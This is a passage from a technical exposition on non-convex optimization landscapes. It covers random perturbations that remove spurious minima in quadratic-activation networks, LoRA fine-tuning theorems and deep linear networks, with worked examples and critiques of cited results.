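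For the ring of five nodes, the Laplacian has non-zero eigenvalues of about 1.38 and 3.62, a ratio of 2.62, so three columns are enough. With two columns, the evenly spaced arrangement is a spurious minimum. Small changes to the cost that keep the same solution barely change the ratio, so the condition holds for a neighbourhood of costs. But the theorem applies to exact second-order points, and checking its condition in advance requires knowing the solution.

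## Two-layer networks with quadratic activation

The dimension count for semidefinite programs also applies to a small class of neural networks. A two-layer network with quadratic activation maps an input x with d entries to

f(x) = (w₁·x)² + … + (w_k·x)²,

where wⱼ holds the weights of hidden unit j. If these vectors are the rows of a k × d matrix W, then f(x) = xᵀWᵀWx, which is linear in the positive semidefinite matrix M = WᵀW. Training the network is therefore a factored problem, with Wᵀ in the role of U and one column for each hidden unit. Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, used this to carry the random perturbation over to neural-network losses.

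### Du and Lee's theorem

Let (xᵢ, yᵢ) for i = 1, …, n be the training examples, and let ℓ be a loss that is convex and twice differentiable in the network's output, such as the squared or the logistic loss. The usual training objective with weight decay is

L(W) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights. Du and Lee add the term ⟨C, WᵀW⟩, where C is a random positive semidefinite matrix of norm at most δ, drawn from a continuous distribution. This term equals the sum of wⱼᵀCwⱼ over all units, so it acts as a second weight decay that penalises some directions of the input space slightly more than others.

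The theorem states that if k(k + 1)/2 > n, the perturbed loss is benign with probability 1. It makes no assumption about the data. For n = 1,000 examples, 45 hidden units are enough, and for 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, 346 are. The theorem matters only for k < d, because wider networks need no perturbation. In that range the network has more than two weights per example, since kd ≥ k(k + 1) > 2n.

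The proof follows the one for semidefinite programs. As a function of M, the perturbed loss is convex, and its matrix of first derivatives is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ + (λ/2)I + C,

where vᵢ is the derivative of ℓ with respect to the output on example i. At a critical point WS = 0, and the n derivatives vᵢ take the place of the m multipliers. They depend on W through the loss, but the count lets them be any n numbers, which is why the theorem holds for every convex smooth loss. With n in place of m, the dimension count shows that if k(k + 1)/2 > n, almost every C leaves a spare hidden unit (one with zero weights after a rotation) at every critical point, so every second-order point is a global minimum.

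The added term lies between 0 and δ‖W‖², so a minimiser Ŵ of the perturbed loss satisfies

L(Ŵ) ≤ min L + δ‖W*‖²,

where W* minimises L. Weight decay limits the size of the unknown W*. If ℓ is never negative, then (λ/2)‖W*‖² ≤ min L, and the bound becomes L(Ŵ) ≤ (1 + 2δ/λ)·min L. A perturbation with δ = λ/200 therefore costs at most 1% of the minimum.

C is chosen to be positive semidefinite so that the closeness bound holds. The dimension count works for any symmetric C, but if C had a negative eigenvalue, the added term could be negative, and the inequality would then fail. Without weight decay, the perturbed loss could even decrease without bound along weight vectors perpendicular to every example.

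### Wide networks need no perturbation

If k ≥ d, Du and Lee prove that L itself is benign, again for any data. If W has rank d, then WS = 0 implies S = 0, so M minimises the convex loss. If W has rank below d, its rank is also below k, so there is a spare unit. They call this a minor generalisation of earlier results, which covered only the squared loss or required k ≥ d + 1.

With positive weight decay, k > n/2 is also enough without a perturbation. This follows from the same moves that rule out exceptional Max-Cut costs for k > n/2. That argument requires k of the vectors Wxᵢ to be linearly independent, which is true when W has rank k because weight decay makes the rows of W linear combinations of the examples. For n = 1,000 and a large d, the theorem therefore relies on the random term only for widths from 45 to 500.

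Some data sets in this range do have spurious minima. Take 14 inputs, 7 hidden units and the squared loss without weight decay. Let uᵢ be the vector of the 7 weights attached to input i, so that the output is ‖Σ xᵢuᵢ‖², and group the inputs into 7 pairs. There are 22 examples:

- 14 examples in which one input is 1 and the rest are 0, with label 20;
- 7 examples in which both inputs of one pair are 1 and the rest are 0, with label −13;
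- one example in which all inputs are 1, with label 2.

Since 7·8/2 = 28 exceeds 22, the width satisfies Du and Lee's condition. At the bad point, each pair consists of two opposite vectors of squared length 20, and the 7 pairs lie on perpendicular axes. The network fits the first 14 labels and outputs 0 on the other examples, so the sum of squared errors is 7·169 + 4 = 1,187.

Let Eⱼ be the sum of the two vectors of pair j, and aⱼ the unit vector along its axis. If the lengths of the half-differences stay fixed, moving away from this point changes the error, to second order, by

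Σⱼ [26‖Eⱼ‖² + 40(aⱼ·Eⱼ)²] − 4‖Σⱼ Eⱼ‖².

If all the Eⱼ equal one vector E, this is (182 + 40 − 196)‖E‖² = 26‖E‖². It is also positive when the Eⱼ differ, and changing the lengths only adds to the error. The remaining perturbations rotate the axes and leave the error unchanged, so the point is a local minimum.

This point is not a global minimum. If all 7 pairs share a single axis, the vectors can tilt in a common direction perpendicular to it. The term with the factor 40 then vanishes, and the change is −14‖E‖². The best such tilt gives an error of about 1,186.98 and uses only two hidden units. The gap is tiny, but it shows that the width condition alone does not make the landscape benign. Weight decay would not help in general, since in this example it has the same effect as lowering the first 14 labels.

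Later papers sometimes leave out the perturbation when they cite the theorem. For instance, *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (2018) reports that the squared loss has no spurious local minima once the width is at least √(2n). The example contradicts that version, since it has 7 units and √(2n) = √44 ≈ 6.6. It does not contradict Du and Lee's own statement, because a random C makes the error depend on the angles between the axes, which tilts the valley.

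### How long training takes

As in Max-Cut, the slope of the tilted valley is proportional to the size of the noise. Du and Lee's theorem does not bound such slopes or the negative curvature at saddles, so it does not imply a bound on running time.

Training can be very slow even when the landscape is benign. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that compose multilinear maps along a tree. For these networks, every local minimum of minimal norm is global, yet gradient descent cannot learn some functions they can represent, such as parities, in polynomially many steps. The paper identifies highly degenerate saddles as the obstacles. Du and Lee's perturbation excludes such saddles for quadratic networks, but a strict saddle with tiny curvature can also cause long delays.

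For k ≥ d + 1, one unit is always spare, so the argument for approximate second-order points of semidefinite programs works without any perturbation. If the gradient has norm at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −ε_H, it gives

L(W) ≤ min L + (ε_H/2)‖W*‖² + (ε/2)‖W‖.

Weight decay keeps ‖W‖ bounded as long as the loss does not rise. Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, prove a bound of the same form without weight decay. They assume Gaussian inputs, labels generated by another quadratic network, and a number of examples between about d log d and d². Under these assumptions, approximate second-order points have a small training loss, and several algorithms find them in polynomial time.

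The theorem of Bhojanapalli and colleagues on penalised semidefinite programs fills the gap for k < d and the squared loss. Du and Lee's problem has the form the theorem covers, with constraint matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, right-hand sides yᵢ, penalty weight 1/n and cost matrix (λ/2)I. This cost matrix is positive definite, so the theorem's bound on the residuals holds for small Gaussian noise. However, the theorem requires a larger width. If the logarithm in its condition is 10, n = 1,000 examples require more than 3√10,000 = 300 hidden units instead of 45. If d is below 300, using d + 1 units and no noise is simpler.

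### Outputs that cannot be negative

Du and Lee fix every output weight at 1, so the network's output is a sum of squares and therefore nonnegative. Its squared error on an example with label −1 is at least 1, and if the sign of the output determines the class, the network never predicts the negative class. A global minimum of the training loss can therefore fit the data poorly even when the landscape is benign.

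Soltanolkotabi and colleagues avoid the restriction by fixing at least d positive and at least d negative output weights, which requires k ≥ 2d. The landscape is then benign for the squared loss and any data, without a perturbation. If n is between d and a constant multiple of d², the minimum loss is zero for almost every set of inputs, whatever the labels.

The perturbed theorem extends in the same way. We write W₊ for the weights of the hidden units with output weight 1, and W₋ for the weights of those with output weight −1. The loss is jointly convex in W₊ᵀW₊ and W₋ᵀW₋, and the dimension count applies to each group separately. For 1,000 examples, 45 units of each sign and the same random term are therefore enough to make the landscape benign.

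Training the output weights as well can create spurious local minima at any width, as Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann (2020) show by example in *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks*. Suppose that the labels come from a positive definite quadratic form, all output weights are negative and W = 0. This network outputs 0 on every input. In any nearby network the output weights are still negative, so its outputs are at most 0 and no closer to the positive labels than 0 is. The point is therefore a spurious local minimum.

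Gradient descent can reach such points. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of small steps) keeps the difference αⱼ² − ½‖wⱼ‖² constant for every output weight αⱼ. If this difference is positive at the start, αⱼ can never reach zero, so it cannot change sign. If all output weights start with the wrong sign and all the differences are positive, gradient flow either diverges or converges to a spurious point. Such starting points form a set of non-zero volume.

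These minima are degenerate because the loss does not depend on the output weights when W = 0. Weight decay on both layers removes this flatness but makes the origin, where all weights are zero, a non-degenerate local minimum for any data and any width. This happens because the network's output is of third order in the weights, so the Hessian at the origin is exactly λI. The minimum is spurious whenever some network achieves a lower loss, and no sufficiently small perturbation can remove it. Its basin shrinks as λ decreases, so it mainly affects runs that start with very small weights.

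Kazemipour and colleagues instead add the term α‖x‖² to the network's output, with a trainable coefficient α. At a critical point, the derivative with respect to α is zero, so the matrix Σ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ has trace zero, where rᵢ is the error on example i. At points that would otherwise be spurious, this matrix has eigenvalues of only one sign, so it must be zero and the point is a global minimum. They prove that, for k ≥ d, stochastic gradient descent from a random start converges to a global minimum with probability 1. The extra term is not small, but it leaves the minimum loss unchanged because a network with d units can already represent ‖x‖².

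A weaker property holds without such a change. A *spurious valley* is a connected region below some loss level that contains no points with loss close to the global minimum. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* shows that quadratic networks with trained output weights have no spurious valleys if k ≥ 2d + 1, and Arjevani and colleagues lower this to k ≥ d. From every point, the loss can then be lowered along a path on which it never rises, but the path may start with a flat stretch where the gradient gives no direction.

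Below width d, bad minima can also be non-degenerate when the output weights are trained. Take two Gaussian inputs, the target 2x₁² − x₂² and a single hidden unit. By Arjevani et al.'s classification of critical points, a unit with a positive output weight can converge to (5/3)x₁², with an expected squared error of 8/3. A unit with a negative output weight can converge to −x₂²/3, with an error of 32/3, four times as large. Apart from a zero eigenvalue from rescaling the two layers, this second minimum is non-degenerate and survives small perturbations.

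The Gaussian case may also be unusually simple. With a single hidden unit and d Gaussian inputs, there are typically d critical functions of rank 1. For some other distributions with independent inputs, Arjevani and colleagues find (3^d − 1)/2 such functions for a set of targets with non-zero volume. With ten inputs, that is 29,524 instead of 10, though the count includes saddles as well as minima.

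### Gradient descent on the unperturbed loss

The spurious minimum with 14 inputs depends on carefully chosen labels, so it is weak evidence that such minima occur with ordinary data. Most later work studies Gaussian inputs with labels from a *teacher*, a second quadratic network whose function the trained network must learn.

Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020) prove in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* that, when k ≥ d, gradient flow from a random start reaches zero training loss without perturbation or weight decay. They obtain a convergence rate only for infinitely many examples, where the loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by time. Zero training loss does not imply that the network has learned the teacher. If the teacher has one hidden unit and d is large, other networks also fit the data perfectly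 when n < 2d.

Another approach is to start descent at a loss low enough to avoid the saddles. For k ≥ d, every critical point of rank d is optimal, so any saddle must be rank-deficient. *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (2019) quantifies an energy barrier between rank-deficient points and the teacher's weights. A descent that begins below this barrier cannot reach the saddles.

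According to *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025), randomly initialised weights lie close to a saddle when d is large, and stochastic gradient descent stays on a plateau for a time proportional to log d before the loss drops sharply. This delay is mild and consistent with the logarithmic time needed to leave a saddle whose negative curvature does not shrink with d.

In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) add weight decay and compute the exact training and test errors of the global minima for k ≥ d, in the limit of large d with n proportional to d². These errors do not depend on the width once the weight decay strength is matched across widths. In simulations with 300 inputs, plain gradient descent agreed closely with the formula. Weight decay on W is a penalty on the trace of M, which favours low-rank matrices, and so networks that need few hidden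 units. Du and Lee had used the same fact to bound the gap between test and training loss. For Gaussian inputs and a loss with bounded slope, their bound is proportional to B²√(d/n), where B is an upper bound on ‖W‖, and does not depend on the number of hidden units.

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies the range k < d, where Du and Lee needed the random term. Martin, Biroli and Bach let the widths of both networks grow in proportion to d and the number of examples in proportion to d², and they use weight decay but no random term. Gradient flow reaches the best loss over all positive semidefinite M when the trained network's width exceeds the rank of the best M, so the network needs hardly any spare units.

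The Barvinok–Pataki argument shows that some best M has rank at most about √(2n). If the best M is unique, the threshold of Martin and colleagues is no higher than Du and Lee's, and it can be far lower. With a teacher of width 0.3d and very many examples, a width of 0.3d is enough, while √(2n) exceeds d once n is above d²/2. Below the threshold of Martin and colleagues, gradient flow ends at a solution that depends on the width. Their analysis suggests that this solution is still the best for that width, but the squared distance to it falls more slowly, like 1/t, compared with 1/t³ above the threshold.

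These results are not yet proven, because Martin and colleagues replace the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ with Gaussian ones and assume that the early dynamics eventually stop affecting the later ones. Simulations agree closely with the predictions over a wide range of settings, including widths below the threshold. Without weight decay, the assumption fails when there are few examples. Gradient descent can then fit all labels, even noisy ones, but the network it finds depends on the size of the initial weights.

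Du and Lee's theorem covers arbitrary data and any smooth convex loss, which none of these later results do for k < d. Its proof depends on the output being linear in WᵀW, which makes the loss convex in this matrix, whose rank is at most the number of hidden units. With a ReLU or sigmoid activation, the output is not a function of WᵀW, because rotating the hidden units changes the output but not WᵀW.

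## Low-rank fine-tuning of large models

In fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained network on a new task, the dimension count can also be used for non-quadratic activations. If the weights change only slightly, the network's output is nearly linear in the change, whatever the activation. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) uses this approximation to extend the random perturbation to large language models.

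### A frozen matrix and a thin update

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) instead keeps a pretrained m × n weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a trainable matrix of low rank, so that the layer maps its input x to

(W₀ + uvᵀ)x,

where u has m rows, v has n rows and both have r columns. For a 768 × 768 matrix and r = 8, this leaves 12,288 numbers to train instead of 589,824. Training usually starts with one factor random and the other zero, so the network begins exactly where pretraining left it.

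As in other factored problems, the loss is not convex in u and v even if it is convex in the update δ = uvᵀ. Doubling u and halving v leaves δ unchanged, but weight decay, which adds (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) to the loss, fixes their relative scale. The smallest value of this penalty over all factorisations of δ is λ‖δ‖_*, where the *nuclear norm* ‖δ‖_* is the sum of its singular values. Weight decay therefore favours low-rank updates.

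### The linearised regime

Let f_j(Xᵢ) be output j of the pretrained network on example i, and let Gᵢⱼ be the m × n matrix of its derivatives with respect to the entries of W₀. In the *linearised regime*, also called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, we replace the output after fine-tuning with its first-order expansion

f_j(Xᵢ) + ⟨Gᵢⱼ, δ⟩.

The linearised model's output can depend on the input Xᵢ in a complicated way, but it is affine in δ. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex in the outputs, and a convex function of an affine function is convex, so the loss is convex in δ. The only remaining non-convexity comes from the factorisation δ = uvᵀ.

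The expansion is accurate when δ is small. Jang and colleagues rely on experiments by Malladi and colleagues, who found in 2023 that prompt-based fine-tuning of language models stays in this regime for many tasks, though not all. Jang and colleagues also ran two tests in which linearised and actual LoRA reached similar accuracies: 87.0% and 86.2% on an image task, and 73.7% and 74.7% on a speech task. But similar accuracies do not show that the two losses have the same landscape.

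### The perturbed loss is benign above rank √(2KN)

Let Q be the matrix with u on top of v. Then QQᵀ is a positive semidefinite matrix of size m + n, its upper-right block is uvᵀ, and its trace is ‖u‖² + ‖v‖². The linearised loss with weight decay is therefore a convex function of QQᵀ, and LoRA becomes a factored problem in which Q has r columns. Jang and colleagues add ⟨P, QQᵀ⟩ to this loss, where P is a random positive semidefinite matrix of norm at most ε.

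For N examples and K outputs, they prove that if r(r + 1)/2 > KN, the perturbed loss is benign for almost every P. The proof follows Du and Lee's. At a critical point,

(B(S) + λI + 2P)Q = 0,

where S is a combination of the KN matrices Gᵢⱼ, and B(S) has S and Sᵀ as its off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. The dimension count with KN in place of n then shows that Q has a spare column. If we fine-tune several weight matrices with the same r, we can stack all their factors into u and v, and the threshold stays the same.

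The inequality for non-negative perturbations bounds the perturbation bias. Let δ* minimise the unperturbed loss with the penalty λ‖δ‖_*. Its balanced factors satisfy ‖Q*‖² = 2‖δ*‖_*, so the perturbation adds at most 2ε‖δ*‖_* at Q*. Every second-order point of the perturbed loss therefore has an objective value within 2ε‖δ*‖_* of the unperturbed minimum. Restricting the rank does not raise this minimum, because the Barvinok–Pataki argument gives a solution whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN. As with quadratic networks, the bias is at most 2ε/λ times the minimum.

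The required rank is modest only for small data sets. With 10,000 examples and two outputs, it is 200, and a rank-200 update of a 768 × 768 matrix has 307,200 trainable parameters, more than half as many as the full matrix. If the outputs are scores for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a single example requires rank 316. For cross-entropy, we can replace KN with (K − 1)N because the derivatives of the loss with respect to one example's K outputs add up to zero. This halves the value for two labels but barely changes it for a large vocabulary.

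### Experiments with 32 examples

Jang and colleagues tested a linearised version of the language model RoBERTa-base on six text classification tasks, with N = 32 and K = 2. KN is then 64, and r(r + 1)/2 is 55 for r = 10 and 66 for r = 11, so the theorem requires r ≥ 11. (With the smaller count for cross-entropy, r = 8 is enough.) As a baseline, they minimised the convex loss over full matrices δ, using a method that converges to the global minimum. Each step of this method takes a lot of computation, so they trained only the query and value matrices of the last layer, which help determine how words in the input influence each other.

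LoRA reached the same training loss as the baseline but took longer at lower ranks. The image experiments (48 examples, 3 labels) and speech experiments (64 examples, 4 labels) gave the same pattern. Jang and colleagues suspect that low ranks create plateaus or saddles that slow gradient descent. Their theorem, like Du and Lee's, does not rule this out.

Later work on running times does not close this gap. Wang, Liu and Lui (2026), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove that gradient descent on LoRA can find a point with a gradient of size ε in O(ε^(−4)) steps, improving on a bound that was exponential in 1/ε². But such a point may be far from any minimum. For example, the origin u = v = 0 is a critical point of every LoRA loss.

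### Does the theorem say anything about P = 0?

These experiments, like ordinary LoRA training, used no random term. Jang and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply to P = 0, but they read it as showing that LoRA "generically" has no spurious local minima. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) omits this qualification and reports that the landscape has no spurious local minima once the rank is at least √N.

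"Almost every P" does not settle what happens at the single point P = 0. A better argument for the generic reading varies the gradient matrices Gᵢⱼ instead. Suppose that P = 0 and λ > 0. The equation for critical points then becomes

Sv = −λu and Sᵀu = −λv,

so if Q has rank r, the number λ must be a singular value of S at least r times over. The m × n matrices with this property form a set that lacks r(r + 1)/2 dimensions. Since S is a combination of only KN matrices, for almost every choice of the Gᵢⱼ no combination has the property when r(r + 1)/2 > KN. Every critical point then has a spare column, and the linearised loss is benign without any perturbation.

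But the gradient matrices of a real network have a special structure. If a layer receives a single input vector h, the derivative of an output with respect to the layer's weights has the form ghᵀ, a matrix of rank 1. If the input has several words, the derivative is a sum of such matrices, one per word. Matrices of low rank have zero volume among all m × n matrices, so a result for "almost every" choice of the Gᵢⱼ may not cover the ones that occur in practice. The generic reading is plausible for LoRA with weight decay, and the experiments agree with it, but a proof would have to account for this structure.

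### Dropping the linearisation

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, study the actual loss f(X) of the update X = uvᵀ, which need not be convex. They assume that f(X) + λ‖X‖_* has a global minimiser X* of rank r* ≤ r. They also assume two restricted curvature bounds for all X of rank at most r within distance D of X*:

- ⟨∇f(X) − ∇f(X*), X − X*⟩ ≥ α‖X − X*‖² for some α > 0;
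- the second derivative of f is at most β in directions UX + XV, where U and V have rank 1.

If 2α > β, every second-order point in this region is a global minimum. If 2α ≤ β, there may also be spurious ones. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of X. A spurious second-order point must then have full rank r, with

σ_r ≥ (2α/β)σ_{r*},

and its squared distance from X* must be at least

(σ²_{r*+1} + … + σ²_r) / (1 − 2ασ_{r*}/(βσ_r)).

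The proof extends the spare-column argument. At a second-order point, replacing the weakest direction of X with a new one cannot lower the loss, up to second order, so X violates the optimality condition of the full problem by at most βσ_r. If σ_r = 0, there is a spare column and no violation, and α > 0 then implies X = X*. If σ_r is small compared with σ_{r*}, a violation this small is possible, given α, only if X = X*.

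Kim and colleagues describe convergence to a spurious point as failing "loudly", since such a point has high rank and large norm. For β/α = 8, the smallest of its r singular values is at least a quarter of the r*-th, which would be easy to notice. The claim about the norm is weaker. Their lower bound on ‖X‖ is the square root of the distance bound minus ‖X*‖, which can be negative. Their inequalities also imply

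βσ_r‖X*‖_* ≥ α‖X − X*‖²,

which does keep spurious points away from zero. But for r = 8, β/α = 8 and a solution of rank 1, these inequalities still allow a spurious point with only about 30% of the solution's norm.

### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues first checked whether low-rank solutions exist. They fine-tuned all query and value matrices of RoBERTa-base on the sentiment task SST-2 without a rank limit. The highest rank of any update fell from 749 without weight decay to 107 with weight decay λ = 0.001, 5 at λ = 0.005 and 3 at λ = 0.01. A vision model on the image benchmark CIFAR-100 behaved similarly, but weight decay noticeably reduced its test accuracy.

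They then estimated α and β for the last layer on SST-2 from 1,000 random samples within distance D = 5. The ratio β/α was 8.0 at rank 8, 18.7 at rank 16 and 321 at rank 32. At rank 64, α was negative, so the theorem no longer applied. Sampling can only overestimate α and underestimate β, so the true ratios are at least this large. None is close to the required value of 2. At rank 32, the theorem guarantees only that the smallest singular value of a spurious point is at least 0.6% of the r*-th, so a failure might not be obvious.

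To find a spurious minimum, Kim and colleagues trained with r = 8 and λ = 0.01 from several starting points. Training reached the global minimum from the standard start and from three smaller random starts. The run that started with large Gaussian entries in both factors ended at a solution with higher loss, high rank, large norm and poor test accuracy. If those entries have a standard deviation of 0.2, the initial update has a norm of about 87, so the run began far outside the region in which they had estimated α and β. This run shows that LoRA training can fail, but not that it fails where the theorem applies.

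Kim and colleagues argue that normal training avoids such points because it starts at X = 0 and because weight decay favours low rank. The experiment supports the claim that the starting point matters. Their lemma on weight decay adds little, because its bound on the approximate rank grows with the batch size and with 1/(learning rate × λ). With a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.005, λ = 0.01 and a relative error of 0.1, the bound is about 9 million, while the matrices have rank at most 768.

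### The random term adds no curvature

Kim and colleagues also remark that their theorem completely includes the 2024 theorem, because the perturbation "ensures 2α = 2ε > β = ε", but their definitions contradict this.

The constants α and β describe the loss as a function of X. But ⟨P, QQᵀ⟩ is not a function of X = uvᵀ, since doubling u and halving v changes it while leaving X the same. Minimising it over all factorisations of X gives a weighted version of the nuclear norm, which grows linearly when we scale X up and so has no curvature in that direction.

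The linearised loss does not provide the missing curvature either. Let r ≤ min(m, n) and r(r + 1)/2 > KN, and fix an r-dimensional space that contains the columns of X*. The matrices Y whose columns lie in this space have rn ≥ r(r + 1)/2 > KN free parameters, so some non-zero Y satisfies all KN equations ⟨Gᵢⱼ, Y⟩ = 0. Moving from X* to X* + tY changes no output on any training example, keeps the rank at most r, and leaves the gradient unchanged. So α = 0, and the condition 2α > β cannot hold.

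The values α = β = ε would be correct for the function (ε/2)‖X‖² on its own. Adding this function to the linearised loss raises α from 0 to ε and β to β + ε, so the condition becomes 2ε > β + ε, or ε > β. The added term would then need to be more strongly curved than the loss, so it could not be arbitrarily small.

The two theorems therefore cover different situations. The theorem of Jang and colleagues requires few examples relative to the rank, so the training data leave many updates undetermined, whereas that of Kim and colleagues requires data that determine every low-rank update near X*.

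### Higher rank in exchange for worse curvature

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, relax the condition 2α > β by using more columns than the solution needs. They bound the second derivative between α and β in all low-rank directions along the line from X* to the candidate point. In terms of these constants, a second-order point is global if

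r/r* > (β/α − 1)².

For r = r*, this condition is again 2α > β. For β/α = 3, any rank more than four times that of the solution is enough.

This would be a practical recipe if α and β did not depend on r, but in Kim and colleagues' measurements the ratio rises quickly with r. The table compares the condition with their SST-2 values, where r* = 3 at λ = 0.01. The comparison is rough because the two papers define α and β somewhat differently.

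| Rank r | Measured β/α | Required r/r* | Actual r/r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.0 | 49 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 18.7 | 313 | 5.3 |
| 32 | 321 | 102,000 | 10.7 |

Raising the rank moves this example further from the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues suggest another way to meet the condition, by choosing training data that respond to more of the low-rank directions and so raise α. On the language inference task MNLI, subsets balanced across groups of examples with similar gradients gave better overall accuracy than subsets of the same size drawn mostly from a few groups.

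They also found that a higher rank lowered the best validation loss in practice, from 0.850 at rank 4 to 0.775 at rank 256 on MNLI, but only from 1.230 to 1.224 on CIFAR-100. Faster training at higher ranks, which Jang and colleagues saw in their experiments, would also explain such gains, so the gains are weak evidence about spurious minima.

### Spare columns no longer certify a solution

One can also keep the random perturbation and drop the linearisation. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds essentially the same term ⟨P, QQᵀ⟩ to the actual loss. In a non-linear network, the matrices Gᵢⱼ change during training, so S is no longer confined to a fixed space of dimension KN. But the frozen layers below the adapted matrix always give it the same inputs. If H is the matrix with these inputs as columns, the loss depends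 on the update X only through XH, so its gradient always has the form EHᵀ for some matrix E. These gradients all lie in a space of dimension m·rank(H). Nguyen-Chi and colleagues call this dimension the *bottleneck rank*.

If r(r + 1)/2 exceeds the bottleneck rank, then for almost every P, every critical point has a spare column. This condition requires a much larger r than in the linearised regime. For 32 input vectors and m = 768, r must be at least 222 instead of 11. If the inputs span all 768 dimensions, r must be at least 1,086, which is more than the rank of any 768 × 768 matrix. Adapting several layers raises the required r further.

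In the linearised regime, a second-order stationary point with a spare column is globally optimal, but the proof uses convexity. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues show that this argument fails for the actual loss. For any r ≥ 2, there is a smooth loss with a strict spurious minimum at u = v = 0 that remains under every sufficiently small perturbation P.

A simple example has a single adapted weight, so that X = u·v is a number, and a network with output X² and label 1. With λ = 0.1, the loss is

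(X² − 1)² + 0.05(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²).

At the origin the loss equals 1 and its Hessian is 0.1 times the identity, so the origin is a strict local minimum for every r. If u and v are the same unit vector, the loss is 0.1. Adding ⟨P, QQᵀ⟩ can only increase the curvature at the origin, and it raises the loss at the better point by at most 2‖P‖, so the origin remains a spurious minimum whenever ‖P‖ < 0.45. The linearised problem doesn't have this better solution, because the derivative of X² at 0 is zero. Its output is therefore always 0, and the origin is its global minimum.

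The standard initialisation, with u = 0 and v random, does not help here. The derivative with respect to u is zero and weight decay shrinks v, so gradient descent without noise converges to the origin. Noise, or the random term itself, may push u away from zero while v is still large, but a run that has come close to the origin stays there. The theorem of Kim and colleagues does not apply, because moving from the minimiser near X = 1 to X = 0 gives a negative α.

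Combining the two approaches would exclude such examples. If α > 0 around the perturbed minimiser, every second-order point in that region that has a spare column is global, and the random term guarantees the spare column. But when r > r*, α can be positive only if the inputs in H span all n dimensions, since otherwise some rank-1 update has no effect on the training data. The bottleneck rank is then mn, and r has to be about √(2mn), which is larger than m or n, so LoRA saves no parameters.

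Nguyen-Chi and colleagues also bound the perturbation bias, but only for global minimisers of the perturbed loss, which training may not find. Their experiments concern a different result, a bound on the rank of the best solution. They adapted one query block in each of two layers of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The training loss came close to that of full fine-tuning when the rank was at or above their estimated threshold, and ended higher when the rank was below it.

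## Deep linear networks, where removing flatness can create bad minima

In deep linear networks, a small quadratic penalty can remove every degenerate critical point and at the same time turn the origin into a spurious local minimum. A deep linear network multiplies its input x by L weight matrices in turn, so its output is

W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x.

A deep linear network has L − 1 hidden layers and can represent only linear functions. Its loss is still non-convex in the weights, so the network is a simple model for studying the effects of depth.

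### Flat saddles but no bad minima

In 1989 Baldi and Hornik conjectured that the squared loss of these networks has no spurious local minima. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved this for any depth and layer widths. Let the columns of X and Y be the training inputs and labels. The proof assumes that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that the input dimension is at least the output dimension, and that YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ has distinct eigenvalues. Every critical point is then a global minimum or a saddle. With one hidden layer, every saddle is strict, meaning that it has a direction of negative curvature, but with two or more, some saddles are not strict. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) extends the result on minima to other differentiable losses, provided that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower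 of the input and output layers. It also requires every critical point of the loss, as a function of the product matrix W_L ⋯ W₁, to be a global minimum.

The smallest example has three layers with one weight each and a single training example with input 1 and label 1:

f(w) = ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)².

The global minima form the surface w₁w₂w₃ = 1. At every other critical point, at least two weights are zero and the loss is ½. At (t, 0, 0) with t ≠ 0, the Hessian has eigenvalues t, −t and 0. The zero eigenvalue comes from a symmetry, since multiplying one weight by a constant and dividing another by it leaves the loss unchanged. At the origin, the whole Hessian is zero. The symmetry leaves the origin in place, so it does not explain these zero eigenvalues, and the origin is the only critical point where this happens. The origin is a saddle because the loss near it is about ½ − w₁w₂w₃.

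This saddle slows training but almost never stops it. In the limit of small steps, gradient descent keeps the differences w₁² − w₂² and w₂² − w₃² constant. A run can therefore reach the origin only if all three weights start with the same absolute value, which has probability 0 for a random start. From (s, s, s) with a small positive s, escape takes about 1/s time, whereas the escape time from a strict saddle grows only like log(1/s).

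### A different penalty for every weight

Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The loss surface of deep linear networks*, set out to remove all flat sets of critical points. To the loss L(w) of a network with N weights, they add

½(λ₁w₁² + … + λ_N w_N²),

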